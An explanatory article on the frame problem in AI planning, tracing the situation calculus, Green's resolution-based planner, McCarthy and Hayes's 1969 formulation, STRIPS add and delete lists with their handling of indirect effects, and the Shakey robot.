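# The frame problem, STRIPS add and delete lists, and the indirect effects of actions

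## Planning as logical proof

The frame problem is the problem of describing what actions change without also listing everything they leave unchanged. It arose in automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that builds programs to work out in advance which actions will achieve a goal. McCarthy and Hayes named the problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). Two years later, a planner called STRIPS avoided much of it by keeping a list of each action's changes and treating everything else as unchanged. Such a list can miss an action's knock-on changes, which researchers call indirect effects or ramifications. For example, if a robot pushes a box with a lamp on top, the lamp moves too, but a planner whose list mentions only the box will still have the lamp in its old position.

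A planner takes as input a description of the initial state, a set of available actions and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold for it to be possible, and effects. The output is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one where the goal holds. For a robot in a room of boxes, the initial state might put box 1 at place A, the actions might be pushes from one place to another, and the goal might be to have box 1 at place C. "Push box 1 from A to B, then from B to C" would be an acceptable output. This formulation apparently goes back to a 1966 technical report by Herbert Simon, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The planner works only from the description, without moving anything in the room, so a plan that is correct according to the description can still fail when the robot carries it out.

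### Situations, fluents and effect statements

Reasoning about pushes in logic requires a way to state that a box is in one place before a push and in another after it. Ordinary logical statements have no tense, so at(box1, A) is simply true or false. McCarthy (1963), in *Situations, Actions, and Causal Laws*, solved this by giving such statements an extra argument, the situation in which they hold. The memo was part of the plan for the Advice Taker, a program that would decide what to do by reasoning from facts, and that users could improve by telling it new facts instead of rewriting it. Six years later, McCarthy and Hayes reworked the formalism as the situation calculus.

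A situation is the state of affairs reached after a given sequence of actions. The situation before any action is usually called s0. McCarthy and Hayes defined a situation as the complete state of the universe at an instant, and added that nobody will ever describe one completely. A program holds some facts about a situation and deduces others. Fluents are facts and quantities that can differ between situations. McCarthy took the word from Newton, who used it for physical quantities that depend on time. For example, at(box1, A, s0) means that box 1 is at place A in situation s0. The value of the fluent "at" is true or false, and the value of the fluent time(s) is a number.

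Actions have names as well. The expression push(box1, A, B) stands for the action of pushing box 1 from A to B, and a function called result connects actions to situations: result(push(box1, A, B), s0) is the situation that comes about when the robot performs that push in s0. (McCarthy and Hayes gave the function a further argument for the person acting, which a single robot makes unnecessary.) Since the value of result is itself a situation, it can go into another result, and a chain of actions becomes one nested expression:

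```
result(push(box1, B, C), result(push(box1, A, B), s0))
```

The expression names the situation in which the robot has pushed box 1 from A to B and then from B to C. Reading its actions from the innermost outward gives the plan.

So far nothing connects pushing with where boxes end up. That takes an effect statement:

```
∀x ∀p ∀q ∀s [ at(x, p, s) ∧ movable(x)  →  at(x, q, result(push(x, p, q), s)) ]
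```

In words, for all objects x, places p and q, and situations s, if x is movable and is at p in s, then x is at q in the situation that results from pushing x from p to q in s. The conditions to the left of the arrow are the preconditions. McCarthy and Hayes's own example is opening a safe. If a person is at the safe and has a key that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation that results from the person opening it with the key.

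Other writers state the preconditions separately. In an example by Brachman and Levesque (2005), a robot can always pick up a block but can drop one only if it is holding it. Under a separate effect statement, any dropped block ends up on the floor. A plan must then pass an extra test, that each action is possible when its turn comes. Without this test, "drop block B" would count as a complete plan for getting B onto the floor, even though B is on the table and the robot's hand is empty.

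Oddly, the function result usually has a value even for an action whose preconditions fail, but the effect statement doesn't specify what the resulting situation is like. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, it is as if anyone could perform the action of spending a million dollars at any time, with no particular outcome guaranteed to those who lack the money.

### What it means to follow from premises

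A conclusion follows from a set of premises if it is true on every interpretation that makes all the premises true, so one interpretation with true premises and a false conclusion is enough to show that the conclusion does not follow. An interpretation specifies what the symbols refer to and which facts hold, and can be thought of as a fully detailed possible world. For example, suppose the premises are the effect statement above, the fact that box 1 is movable and the fact that box 1 is at A in s0. It follows that box 1 is at B in result(push(box1, A, B), s0), because this is true on every interpretation that makes the premises true. Nothing follows about where box 2 is in s0, because some of these interpretations put it at A and others put it at C.

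Classical logic is monotonic, which means that if a statement follows from a set of premises, it also follows from any larger set that contains them. A statement follows from premises when it is true in every interpretation that makes them all true. Adding premises can rule out some of these interpretations but cannot introduce new ones, so the statement is still true in all those that remain.

Mathematicians rely on this property, but everyday reasoning does not have it. In the stock example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), people who hear that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety flies, then withdraw the conclusion when they hear that Tweety is a penguin. Suppose that someone working on the box problem learns that box 1 is bolted to the floor. They add this as a premise, together with the statements that pushing a bolted object leaves it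 in place and that nothing is in two places at once. The old conclusion, that box 1 ends up at B, still follows, but so does the new one, that it stays at A. The premises now contradict each other, so no interpretation makes all of them true. Every statement then follows from them, because no interpretation can serve as a counterexample. Someone has to repair the premises by hand, for instance by withdrawing the claim that box 1 is movable. A proof that a plan works therefore gives a guarantee that later facts cannot cancel, but only because the premises had to allow for every exception beforehand.

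### A plan as the by-product of a proof

Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, used this apparatus to build a working planner at the Stanford Research Institute. The program, QA3, was a general question-answering system in which users typed facts and questions as logical statements. QA3 treated the facts as axioms and each question as a theorem to prove.

Green posed a planning problem as a question about existence, such as whether there is a situation s in which box 1 is at C. A robot also needs to know which actions lead to that situation, and the proof provides them. It builds the situation from s0 one action at a time, and the name of the final situation lists those actions.

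QA3 proved theorems by refutation, assuming that the theorem was false and looking for a contradiction. Its rule of inference, called resolution, works on clauses, which are statements of the form "this or that or the other". When one clause contains a statement and another contains its negation, resolution removes the pair and joins what is left into a new clause, filling in variables where necessary to make the two match. To recover the object whose existence it had proved, QA3 attached a tag to the denial of the question. Green's *Theorem-Proving by Resolution as a Basis for Question-Answering Systems* illustrates the tag with the question "Who is an animal?", put to a program given only the facts that Smith is a man and that every man is an animal. The denial becomes "y is not an animal, or ANSWER(y)". Resolving it with the fact about men gives "x is not a man, or ANSWER(x)", and resolving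 that with the fact about Smith leaves ANSWER(Smith). The tag plays no part in the inferences, but it undergoes the same substitutions as the rest of its clause, so it contains the answer when the program reaches a contradiction.

The box problem goes the same way. Green wrote push as a function that leads directly from one state to the next, and had a separate axiom for each of the two pushes with no condition about movability. With result in place of Green's notation, the whole proof takes seven lines:

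```
1. not at(box1,C,s)  or  ANSWER(s)
       (denial of the goal)
2. not at(box1,B,s)  or  at(box1,C,result(push(box1,B,C),s))
       (effect statement)
3. not at(box1,B,s)  or  ANSWER(result(push(box1,B,C),s))
       (from 1 and 2)
4. not at(box1,A,s)  or  at(box1,B,result(push(box1,A,B),s))
       (effect statement)
5. not at(box1,A,s)  or  ANSWER(result(push(box1,B,C),result(push(box1,A,B),s)))
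       (from 3 and 4)
6. at(box1,A,s0)
       (initial situation)
7. ANSWER(result(push(box1,B,C),result(push(box1,A,B),s0)))
       (from 5 and 6)
```

Line 1 means "either box 1 is not at C in s, or s is an answer". The last push of the plan appears inside the tag in line 3, the first push in line 5, and the starting point in line 7. This proof runs backwards from the goal. A different search strategy might fill in the actions in another order, but Green proved that the answers are correct whatever the strategy.

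QA3 also solved a puzzle from McCarthy's 1963 memo, in which a monkey must get bananas that hang out of reach. It used eight axioms to produce a three-step plan: move the box under the bananas, climb onto it, and reach for the bananas. Green conceded that the axioms were crude.

A proof of existence does not always contain a usable plan. Green described a machine that has to get from a to d. Its first action takes it to either b or c, but the axioms don't determine which, and reaching d takes a different second action from each. QA3 could prove that d was reachable, but its answer was only that one of two action sequences would work, which a machine cannot execute as a plan. Green added axioms for a test and a conditional operation, and instructed the prover to reject any clause with two incompatible answers. The answer was then a small program that takes the first action, tests where the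 machine is, and chooses the second action accordingly.

Green intended the method for the institute's robot, a cart with a television camera, a range-finder and bumpers but no arm, so it could only push objects. He presented this application as work in progress and did not expect the axioms to predict exactly where a pushed object would stop, given slippage and an uneven floor. The robot was to push, back up, look, compare the object's position with the predicted one and plan again. The proof guarantees that the plan will work only to the extent that the axioms describe the room accurately.

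### What follows, and how to find it

McCarthy and Hayes divided intelligence into two parts. The epistemological part is a representation of the world from which the solution of a problem follows, and the heuristic part is the mechanism that finds the solution and decides what to do. They judged that most earlier work in AI had gone into the heuristic part, and devoted their own paper entirely to the epistemological part. They illustrated the division with two imagined programs. The "reasoning program" searches for a strategy that it can prove will solve its problem, then executes it. The "Missouri program", whose motto is "Show me", does no searching. A human experimenter supplies the proof, and the program acts once it has checked that the steps are valid. The Missouri program therefore needs no heuristics, but like the reasoning program it needs premises from which the right conclusion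 follows.

In *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1977) later proposed a test for telling the two kinds of failure apart. The test uses a hypothetical robot that stores its observations as sentences, adds other sentences only when they follow from those it already has, and acts whenever it deduces that it should. If no choice of deductions would get the robot to its goal, however fast it ran, its theory is epistemologically inadequate. If some choice would, but no program could find it at a reasonable speed, the theory is heuristically inadequate. McCarthy thought most formalisms of the day were epistemologically inadequate.

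Green's experiments show that how one states the facts affects how hard it is to find what follows from them. Resolution is complete, meaning that it will find a proof of any theorem that follows from the axioms, given enough time and space, but completeness sets no limit on how much of either it will need. Several people wrote axioms for the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle of moving a stack of discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one, and many of the versions led to no solution. One version with 13 axioms worked well for three discs, and QA3 found the seven moves after generating 98 clauses and keeping 25. The search could be much harder with four discs. Green also found that a condition ruling out illegal stacks made the search shorter, although leaving it out would not produce wrong answers as long as the prover worked backwards from a legal goal.

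In *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables*, Raphael (1970), who had worked with Green on QA3's predecessor, counted this sensitivity to the encoding among the major disadvantages of Green's approach. The first disadvantage he listed was that after every action, the system had to re-establish every property of the world that the action had left unchanged. For example, to reach the bananas, the monkey must be on the box while the box is under them, so the proof must show that the box is still there after the monkey climbs onto it. One of Green's eight axioms therefore states that a box stays where it is when someone climbs onto it. This is a frame axiom, and without it the proof would stop one step before the monkey reaches the bananas.

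## 1969: McCarthy and Hayes state the frame problem

Green's solution to the monkey-and-bananas problem used a single frame axiom. McCarthy and Hayes found that a proof about a telephone call also needed this kind of axiom, and they worked out how many a larger problem might need.

### The telephone call

In their example, person p wants to talk to person q, and plans to look up q's number in the phone book and then dial it. They wrote seven premises to prove that the plan would work:

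1. p has the phone book in s0.
2. The phone book lists q in s0.
3. Anyone who has the phone book and looks up a listed person then knows that person's number.
4. If q is at home and p has a telephone, then p and q are in conversation in the situation that results from p dialling q's number.
5. q is at home in s0.
6. The object called Telephone is a telephone.
7. p has Telephone in s0.

The conclusion does not follow. Looking up the number takes p from s0 to a new situation, s1, and it is in s1 that p dials. Premise 4 therefore requires q to be at home in s1 and p to have the telephone in s1, but premises 5 and 7 only cover s0. An interpretation in which p's telephone vanishes as soon as p opens the book makes all seven premises true and the conclusion false. (Premise 6 causes no trouble because it has no situation argument, so Telephone is a telephone in every situation.)

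To repair the proof, McCarthy and Hayes extended premise 3 by adding that looking up a number leaves q in the same place and p with the same possessions. The proof then goes through, but they called the additions "quite ad hoc", and another action would require more of them. If p made tea before dialling, for example, the proof would also need premises that making tea changes neither q's location nor p's possessions, and that p still remembers the number afterwards.

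### How many frame axioms?

McCarthy and Hayes estimated that n actions and m fluents might require mn such conditions, one for each pair of an action and a fluent, or 100 for 5 actions and 20 fluents. The exact number is somewhat lower because every action changes something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* puts it at "almost" the full product. If each of the 5 actions changes 2 fluents, 10 of the 100 pairs need effect statements and the other 90 need frame axioms. A sixth action of the same kind would add 2 effect statements and 18 frame axioms. With 100 actions, 1,000 fluents and 3 changes per action, the description would need 300 effect statements and 99,700 frame axioms.

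Variables reduce the number of frame axioms needed. One axiom about "any object x" covers every box in the room, so m can count kinds of fluent, such as position and colour, rather than each box's position separately. Leaving out the situation argument where possible also helps. Green left it out of the statement that the monkey's box is movable, so that fact needed no frame axiom. This works only if no action in the problem can make the box immovable, for example by bolting it to the floor.

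The encyclopedia illustrates the problem with just two actions, painting an object and moving it. In the notation of the situation calculus, their effects are as follows, for all objects x, colours c, places p and situations s:

```
colour(x, c, result(paint(x, c), s))
position(x, p, result(move(x, p), s))
```

Suppose that object A is red and in the house, and that someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. It follows that A ends up in the garden, but not that it ends up blue. A is blue right after the painting, but nothing in the two statements rules out that moving an object changes its colour. Two frame axioms close the gap:

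```
colour(x, c, s)    →  colour(x, c, result(move(x, p), s))
position(x, p, s)  →  position(x, p, result(paint(x, c), s))
```

Under these axioms, an object keeps its colour when someone moves it and its position when someone paints it. This plan needs only the colour axiom, because the move determines A's position regardless of what the painting did. If the move came before the painting, the proof would need the position axiom instead. Someone who writes the axioms without knowing the plans in advance has to include both.

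Frame axioms can also be false. An object does change colour if someone moves it into a pot of paint, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Adding a statement about the pot without changing the frame axiom would produce a contradiction, just as with the bolted box, so someone has to write the exception into the axiom. Green ran into this problem with the robot at the Stanford Research Institute. A single axiom stated that when the robot pushes one object, all the others stay where they are. That axiom took little effort to write, but Green conceded that a pushed object might accidentally strike another and move it. The count of mn therefore understates the work, since many of the axioms will need conditions of their own.

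### Writing the axioms and using them

Even if someone has written all the frame axioms, a theorem prover still has to use them. Thielscher's *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (1999) calls the effort of specifying what actions leave unchanged the representational frame problem, and the effort of computing it the inferential frame problem.

In Thielscher's example, a nephew pours poisoned milk into his aunt's tea, and she drinks the tea and dies. One effect axiom states that mixing something poisonous into a drink makes the drink poisonous. Another states that a living person who drinks poison is no longer alive afterwards. The aunt is alive at the start, but the proof must establish that she is still alive after the nephew pours the milk. This requires a frame axiom stating that people survive the mixing of substances. If the nephew had also stirred the tea, added sugar and carried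 the cup across the room, the proof would have had to show that she was still alive after each of these actions.

Such steps can easily outnumber the steps about change. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, describes four blocks, with B on top of A, and nothing on top of B, C or D. The goal is to have A on C and D on A. The obvious plan is to take B off A, put A on C, and put D on A. A block must be clear, with nothing on top of it, before anything can go on it or before it can go anywhere itself. Gryz shows that the proof breaks down at the first stacking, because nothing establishes that C is still clear once B is off A. The complete proof has to carry four facts forward:

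- C is clear, past the removal of B.
- D is clear, past the removal of B and the stacking of A.
- A is clear, past its own stacking on C.
- A is on C, past the stacking of D.

The three-action plan therefore uses frame axioms five times and effect axioms three times. Carrying 20 facts through a plan of 10 actions takes up to 200 steps. A prover usually tries many plans before it finds one that succeeds, and it must do much of this work for the failed plans too. Green expected the search to take a long time whenever a solution depended on many facts that could change.

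A remedy for one problem may not help with the other. Thielscher points to later axioms that remove the need to write frame axioms, but a prover using them may still have to carry each fact through each situation separately.

### The proposals of 1969

McCarthy and Hayes sketched three ways out, though they did not develop any of them in detail.

One idea came from programming. In ALGOL, a programming language of the time, the statement "n := 5" gives the variable n the value 5 and leaves all other variables alone. Programmers don't have to list the variables that keep their values, because that is simply how assignment works. McCarthy and Hayes suggested declaring a number of fluents as attached to a "frame", and describing each action by the fluents it changes, with all others presumed unchanged. This is apparently where the problem got its name, although Green explained "frame" as a frame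 of reference, meaning the set of relevant conditions. If person p goes from x to y, the description is a single assignment:

```
location(p) := tryfor(y, x)
```

The value of tryfor(y, x) is y if p can get to y, and x if something prevents it. The simpler assignment "location(p) := y" would be right only if p could go anywhere.

Assignment works well as long as the fluents are independent. McCarthy and Hayes noticed that some parts of a situation change independently in some circumstances but not in others. The locations of a lamp and a box, for example, are independent only until someone puts the lamp on the box. They thought that ALGOL's block structure, which nests groups of statements inside one another, might help, but did not pursue the idea.

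McCarthy and Hayes also considered what could go wrong with the telephone call. Someone might have torn out the page with q's number or inked over it, p might be blind, the telephone company might have printed the wrong number, the phone system might be out of order, or q might suddenly be incapacitated. One could add a condition to the premises for each of these, but one can always think of more. (This later became known as the qualification problem.) They proposed writing instead that if q is at home and p dials q's number, then *normally* the two are in conversation. Given "normally Φ", the program may conclude "probably Φ" if Φ is consistent with everything else it has accepted. If it learns that the phone system is broken, and that nobody can talk over a broken system, then Φ is no longer consistent with the rest and the rule no longer applies.

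McCarthy and Hayes thought that the same treatment might work for many of the problems that call for frames. The premises could state once that an action normally leaves a fluent's value unchanged, and later premises could add exceptions, such as the pot of paint, without causing a contradiction. Classical logic does not allow this because it is monotonic, and from 1980 researchers developed logics of default reasoning that do.

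No program can determine in every case whether a statement is consistent with a set of others, so McCarthy and Hayes suggested settling for the cases that a particular proof procedure can handle. They also expected that a program would sometimes derive both "probably Φ" and "probably not Φ", a conflict that should set off a search for the contradiction. They warned that these ideas were very tentative and might turn out to be useless.

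McCarthy and Hayes did not define "probably" as a number. They objected to attaching probabilities to all statements, partly because people do not ordinarily have the information needed to assign them. Under their rules, whatever follows from probable statements is itself probable, no matter how many statements it depends on. If each step of a 100-step plan normally works, the program may conclude that the whole plan will probably work. But if each step worked 99% of the time, independently of the others, the plan would succeed only about 37% of the time.

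Their remaining suggestion drew on a theory of counterfactual statements by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. After each action, the program would assume that everything true before is still true, and add the action's effects. The result will often be inconsistent. If the robot pushes box 1 from A to B, the program now has box 1 in both places. Rescher's theory offers a way of restoring consistency, and the statements it has to remove are the ones the action made false. The advantage is that nobody needs to list these in advance. However, consistency alone may not determine which statements to remove. If there was a lamp on box 1, the program has the box at B and the lamp both at A and on the box. It can restore consistency by dropping the lamp's old position, in which case the lamp moved with the box, or by dropping the statement that the lamp is on the box, in which case it fell off. McCarthy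 and Hayes had not investigated the approach in detail.

### Robots and puzzles

In a 1973 survey, *The Frame Problem and Related Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, Hayes restated the problem as one about the logical structure of a robot's beliefs. After acting, a robot must determine which of its many beliefs about the earlier situation it can keep. Hayes described the proposed solutions in a common notation and related the frame problem to how a robot should adjust its beliefs when evidence contradicts them.

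The problem had become a practical obstacle at the Stanford Research Institute. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, called Green's planner a significant step, but wrote that disadvantages connected with the frame problem had "prevented it from solving nontrivial problems". The planner had solved the Tower of Hanoi with three discs, but puzzles of this kind need unusually few frame axioms. Each move changes the stacks on two of the three pegs, so Green could cover everything that stays the same with one extra clause about the third. Even so, each move took nine resolution steps and two further operations on clauses.

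Fikes and Nilsson noted that a simple table or list can usually represent the state of a puzzle, whereas a robot needs many facts about its own position, the positions and attributes of objects, open spaces and boundaries. Most of these facts stay the same when the robot acts, so the share of the work that goes into frame axioms grows with the size of the description.

Fikes and Nilsson responded by having their planner use the theorem prover only to test conditions in one state of the world at a time, such as whether an action is possible there or whether the goal already holds. A separate procedure produces the description of the next state, so the prover never has to prove that a fact is still true after an action.

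## 1971: STRIPS and its add and delete lists

STRIPS, short for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, uses a version of Green's theorem prover but has no situation arguments. It has a separate description of each state of the world, and produces the next description by deleting some formulas and adding others. Fikes and Nilsson removed the situation arguments at a late stage. In a technical note of October 1970, when the program was still incomplete, they had included these arguments in every formula about a changeable fact.

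### World models and operators

Fikes and Nilsson call the description of one state a world model. It is a set of logical formulas. If the robot is at place a and there are boxes at b, c and d, the model is:

```
ATR(a)
AT(BOX1, b)
AT(BOX2, c)
AT(BOX3, d)
```

ATR gives the robot's position, and AT gives an object's position. A model can also contain general rules, for example that an object in one place is not in any other place. The theorem prover can then show that BOX2 is not at d, although no single formula states it.

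An operator describes an action to the planner. It consists of a precondition, a list of formulas to delete and a list of formulas to add. These are the operators for pushing object k from place m to place n, and for going from m to n without pushing anything:

```
push(k, m, n)
    precondition:  ATR(m) ∧ AT(k, m)
    delete list:   ATR(m), AT(k, m)
    add list:      ATR(n), AT(k, n)

goto(m, n)
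    precondition:  ATR(m)
    delete list:   ATR(m)
    add list:      ATR(n)
```

The letters k, m and n are parameters, which STRIPS replaces with the names of particular objects and places. Before applying an operator, STRIPS uses the theorem prover to check that the precondition follows from the current model. It then removes the formulas on the delete list and inserts those on the add list to produce the next model. This all happens during planning, and a separate routine that drives the robot's motors carries out the action later.

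The delete list matters as much as the add list, because without it, pushing BOX2 from c to b would leave the box recorded in both places. This contradicts the rule that nothing is in two places, and since every statement follows from a contradiction, STRIPS would treat any goal as already achieved.

Fikes and Nilsson put formulas on the delete list if they *might* no longer be true, so a deletion can mean only that the formula's truth is now unknown. For example, their operator pushto, which pushes one object next to another, deletes the pushed object's old coordinates and adds no new ones. The next model has the two objects side by side but no coordinates for the one that moved. A dollar sign on a delete list matches anything, so goto can delete FACING($) without a parameter for the direction the robot was facing.

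The lists are the same in every state, so push needs the parameter m for the starting place. Without such parameters, an action whose result depends on the starting state needs several operators. The textbook section *Representing States, Actions, and Goals* describes a delivery robot that can move clockwise around four locations. Its destination depends on its starting location, so "move clockwise" needs four operators, one for each location.

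### A plan for gathering boxes

In the paper's worked example, the robot has to gather the three boxes in one place. The goal is that there is some place x such that BOX1, BOX2 and BOX3 are all at x. The first two steps of the plan are to go to BOX2 and push it to BOX1:

```
M0 (initial)     M1, after goto(a, c)     M2, after push(BOX2, c, b)

ATR(a)           ATR(c)                   ATR(b)
AT(BOX1, b)      AT(BOX1, b)              AT(BOX1, b)
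AT(BOX2, c)      AT(BOX2, c)              AT(BOX2, b)
AT(BOX3, d)      AT(BOX3, d)              AT(BOX3, d)
```

STRIPS finds these steps by means-ends analysis, a method from an earlier program called GPS (General Problem Solver). The method is to identify a difference between the current state and the goal, choose an action that would reduce it, and make the action's precondition the next goal. Here it works as follows:

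1. The theorem prover tries to prove the goal from M0 and fails. If x is b, BOX1 is already there, but the proof still needs BOX2 and BOX3 at b. STRIPS takes this unfinished proof as the difference between M0 and the goal.
2. STRIPS looks for an operator whose add list would let the proof continue. Since push adds AT(k, n), push(BOX2, m, b) would supply AT(BOX2, b). The starting place m is still open.
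3. The precondition of this push becomes a subgoal: the robot and BOX2 must both be at m. The prover fails again, because BOX2 is at c and the robot is at a. With c for m, only ATR(c) is missing.
4. The operator goto(m, c) adds ATR(c), and its precondition, ATR(m), follows from M0 if m is a. STRIPS applies goto(a, c), which produces M1.
5. The precondition of the push now follows from M1, with c for m. STRIPS applies push(BOX2, c, b), which produces M2.
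6. STRIPS goes back to the original goal and tries to prove it from M2. BOX3 is still missing, and the same procedure adds goto(b, d) and push(BOX3, d, b).

Green's planner had failed on this version of the problem, though it had solved a simpler one that needed only two actions.

STRIPS could also have started with a different push, such as BOX1 to c. It records such alternatives in a search tree, where each node consists of a world model and a list of goals still to achieve from it. It chooses which node to work on next based on how many goals remain and how complicated the unfinished proof is. STRIPS ignores delete lists when it chooses an operator, so the choice is only a good guess. Fikes and Nilsson (1993) point out in *STRIPS, a retrospective* that an operator may delete a formula that the unfinished proof relied on, and the proof may then fail.

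The guesses were good in the three tasks that the 1971 paper reports, which take place in a corridor and four rooms. The tasks needed plans of four to six steps, and every operator that STRIPS applied during the search ended up in the plan. But the plans were not always the shortest possible. To turn on a light switch high on the wall, the robot was to go to a box, climb onto it, climb off, push it to the switch, climb back on and turn on the light. Fikes and Nilsson attributed the unnecessary first climb to the search's tendency to pursue one approach before trying others.

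### Whatever is not deleted stays

BOX1 is at b in all three models, although neither operator mentions it. The formula giving its location remains because neither operator deletes it. Fikes and Nilsson's retrospective defines this STRIPS assumption as the assumption that an operator affects only what its lists explicitly mention.

Green's planner would have needed a frame axiom. The 1970 technical note gives the one for goto. In the notation of the situation calculus, for all objects x, places p, q and r, and situations s:

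```
AT(x, p, s)  →  AT(x, p, result(goto(q, r), s))
```

In words, every object stays where it is when the robot goes somewhere. Pushing needs a similar axiom for the objects that the robot is not pushing. For the four-step plan, a proof in Green's style would use these axioms ten times. It would have to show that BOX1 stays in place during all four actions, BOX3 during the first three, and BOX2 during the first, third and fourth. STRIPS needs neither the axioms nor these proof steps. In the earlier example with 100 actions, 1,000 fluents and 3 changes per action, this eliminates the 99,700 frame axioms, and the operators have to cover only the 300 changes.

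The saving would be smaller if STRIPS had to copy the whole model at every step. Fikes and Nilsson wanted to use initial models with hundreds of formulas, most of them about walls, doors and other things that the robot cannot change. STRIPS therefore stores each formula once, with a flag that makes it visible or invisible to the theorem prover. For each later model, it records only the differences from the initial one. The record for M2 has four entries:

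```
DELETIONS:   ATR(a), AT(BOX2, c)
ADDITIONS:   ATR(b), AT(BOX2, b)
```

It would still have four entries if the model contained another 500 formulas about the building, but the prover would have to search through those formulas when it tested a precondition or a goal. In the three test tasks, which took between 66 and 123 seconds, theorem proving took up 73% to 85% of the time.

The assumption also changes the effect of an omission. If a frame axiom is missing from Green's planner, a fact does not carry over to the next situation, and the planner may fail to find a plan that would have worked. STRIPS instead keeps a false fact in its model when a delete list is missing an entry, and may then produce a plan that will not work. The theorem prover cannot detect the mistake, because it is given only one model at a time and no information about how STRIPS produced it.

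In their retrospective, Fikes and Nilsson called their solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed". They had turned to "ad hoc" representations out of frustration with the problem, at a time when there was no logic of default reasoning to draw on. They also listed other simplifications in STRIPS, which assumes that only one action happens at a time, that actions are effectively instantaneous, and that nothing changes except through the planned actions. If a person moved BOX3 while the robot was pushing BOX2, the planner's model would be wrong even if the operators were perfect.

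### Facts that depend on other facts

Fikes and Nilsson knew it might be impossible to name everything that belongs on a delete list. Suppose box B1 is at a and box B2 is beside it, at a + Δ. STRIPS can derive NEXTTO(B1, B2) from the two positions and add it to the model. If the robot then pushes B1 away, this formula must be deleted too, but the delete list of push contains only positions. Adding NEXTTO to the list would solve this case, but the same problem would arise for every other relation derivable from a position.

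Fikes and Nilsson dealt with this by choosing certain predicates, such as AT and ATR, as primitive. A delete list must cover every primitive fact the action might make false, but it can omit non-primitive facts. Each non-primitive formula in the model has a record of the primitive formulas it depends on, and STRIPS checks that these are all still in the model before using the formula in a proof. The record for NEXTTO(B1, B2) contains AT(B1, a) and AT(B2, a + Δ). After the robot pushes B1 away, AT(B1, a) is no longer in the model, so NEXTTO(B1, B2) is invalid.

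This already handles some indirect effects, but in a limited way. It withdraws old conclusions without adding new ones, so if B1 ends up beside a third box, STRIPS has to derive that separately. It also doesn't update the position of a vase standing on B1, because that position is itself a primitive fact. Nor does it handle facts that depend on the absence of something. A doorway is clear because no box is in front of it, so there is no supporting formula whose deletion would show that the doorway is no longer clear.

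Someone also has to decide which predicates are primitive. McCarthy (1980), in *The Frame Problem in the 1980s*, thought this was easy for blocks on a table, where "x is on y" can be primary and "x is above y" secondary. He doubted that common-sense knowledge in general divides so clearly. In his example, whether Pat's wife, car and clothes went with him from Palo Alto to Boston depends on whether he moved there or was just taking a trip.

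The textbook version of STRIPS still applies the STRIPS assumption only to primitive features and works out all the others from them in each state. In the three test tasks of 1971, however, Fikes and Nilsson put NEXTTO directly on the add and delete lists. The operator pushto adds three NEXTTO facts and deletes any earlier ones that involve the robot or the pushed object, so whoever wrote the operator had to think of all these changes.

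### STRIPS as a single axiom

Researchers often described STRIPS as a special case of the situation calculus that ran faster, but it was not obvious how to express a delete list in logic. McCarthy (1985), in *Formalization of STRIPS in situation calculus*, did it with one axiom. He gave each situation its own database, and wrote db(p, s) for the statement that proposition p is in the database of situation s. The axiom covers two cases, for all propositions p, actions a and situations s:

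```
a possible in s:      db(p, result(a, s))  ≡  add(p, a, s) ∨ (db(p, s) ∧ ¬deleted(p, a, s))
a not possible in s:  db(p, result(a, s))  ≡  db(p, s)
```

If the action is not possible, the database stays as it was. If it is possible, a proposition is in the new database exactly when it was in the old one and the action did not delete it, or when the action added it. For push(BOX2, c, b) in M1, this gives the following results:

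| Proposition | In M1? | Deleted? | Added? | In M2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT(BOX1, b) | yes | no | no | yes |
| AT(BOX2, c) | yes | yes | no | no |
| AT(BOX2, b) | no | no | yes | yes |
| AT(BOX2, d) | no | no | no | no |

An addition overrides a deletion. For example, if the robot "goes" from a to a, the operator both deletes and adds ATR(a), and the robot is still at a afterwards.

One axiom is enough because it treats propositions as objects and so can cover all of them at once. An ordinary frame axiom mentions a particular fluent, such as position or colour, so each fluent needs its own. McCarthy still had to state what each action deletes and adds, as in STRIPS. He illustrated the axiom with four blocks and a five-move plan that takes apart a tower of three and rebuilds it on the fourth. The axiom, the initial database and the descriptions of the moves are enough to prove exactly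 which block is on which at the end.

The axiom describes the contents of a database, which may or may not match the room. McCarthy noted that his example causes no trouble because its propositions are independent, so any of them can be added or deleted without affecting the others. He also passed on a warning from the logician Vladimir Lifschitz that inserting a *true* proposition can break a STRIPS system. In M1, for instance, BOX2 is not at b. If someone inserts this fact as a separate formula, push(BOX2, c, b) does not delete it, and M2 then contains both that formula and the formula that BOX2 is at b.

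### Shakey

Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute called their robot Shakey because its television camera shook so much when it moved. The project ran from 1966 to 1972, and *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) collects the main parts of its technical reports. STRIPS, the robot's planner, put together sequences of ready-made routines, such as going through a door or pushing an object. Each routine handled its own details, such as steering around obstacles. For one set of experiments the initial model had 170 formulas, which the team considered very large compared with those of earlier problem solvers.

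The state after an action often differed from what STRIPS had predicted, so a separate program, PLANEX, supervised each plan's execution. It checked only the facts that the rest of the plan needed. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) gives the example of fetching a box from the next room, where the robot first goes through the door and then pushes the box back through it. Before the push, PLANEX had to check only that the robot and the box were both in the next room and that the door connected the two rooms. It could also skip a step that had become unnecessary or repeat one that had failed, and if no part of the plan was usable, it called STRIPS again.

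In one filmed experiment, Shakey had to cross two rooms and block a doorway with a box. STRIPS produced a five-step plan and stored it in a general form, with parameters for the rooms, doors and box. Someone then put an unexpected box in front of a door on the route. Shakey detected it with the camera and added it to the model, and PLANEX found that the same general plan would work with a different room in the middle. The next task was to move that box away from the door, and STRIPS reused the first four steps of the stored plan as if they were a single operator.

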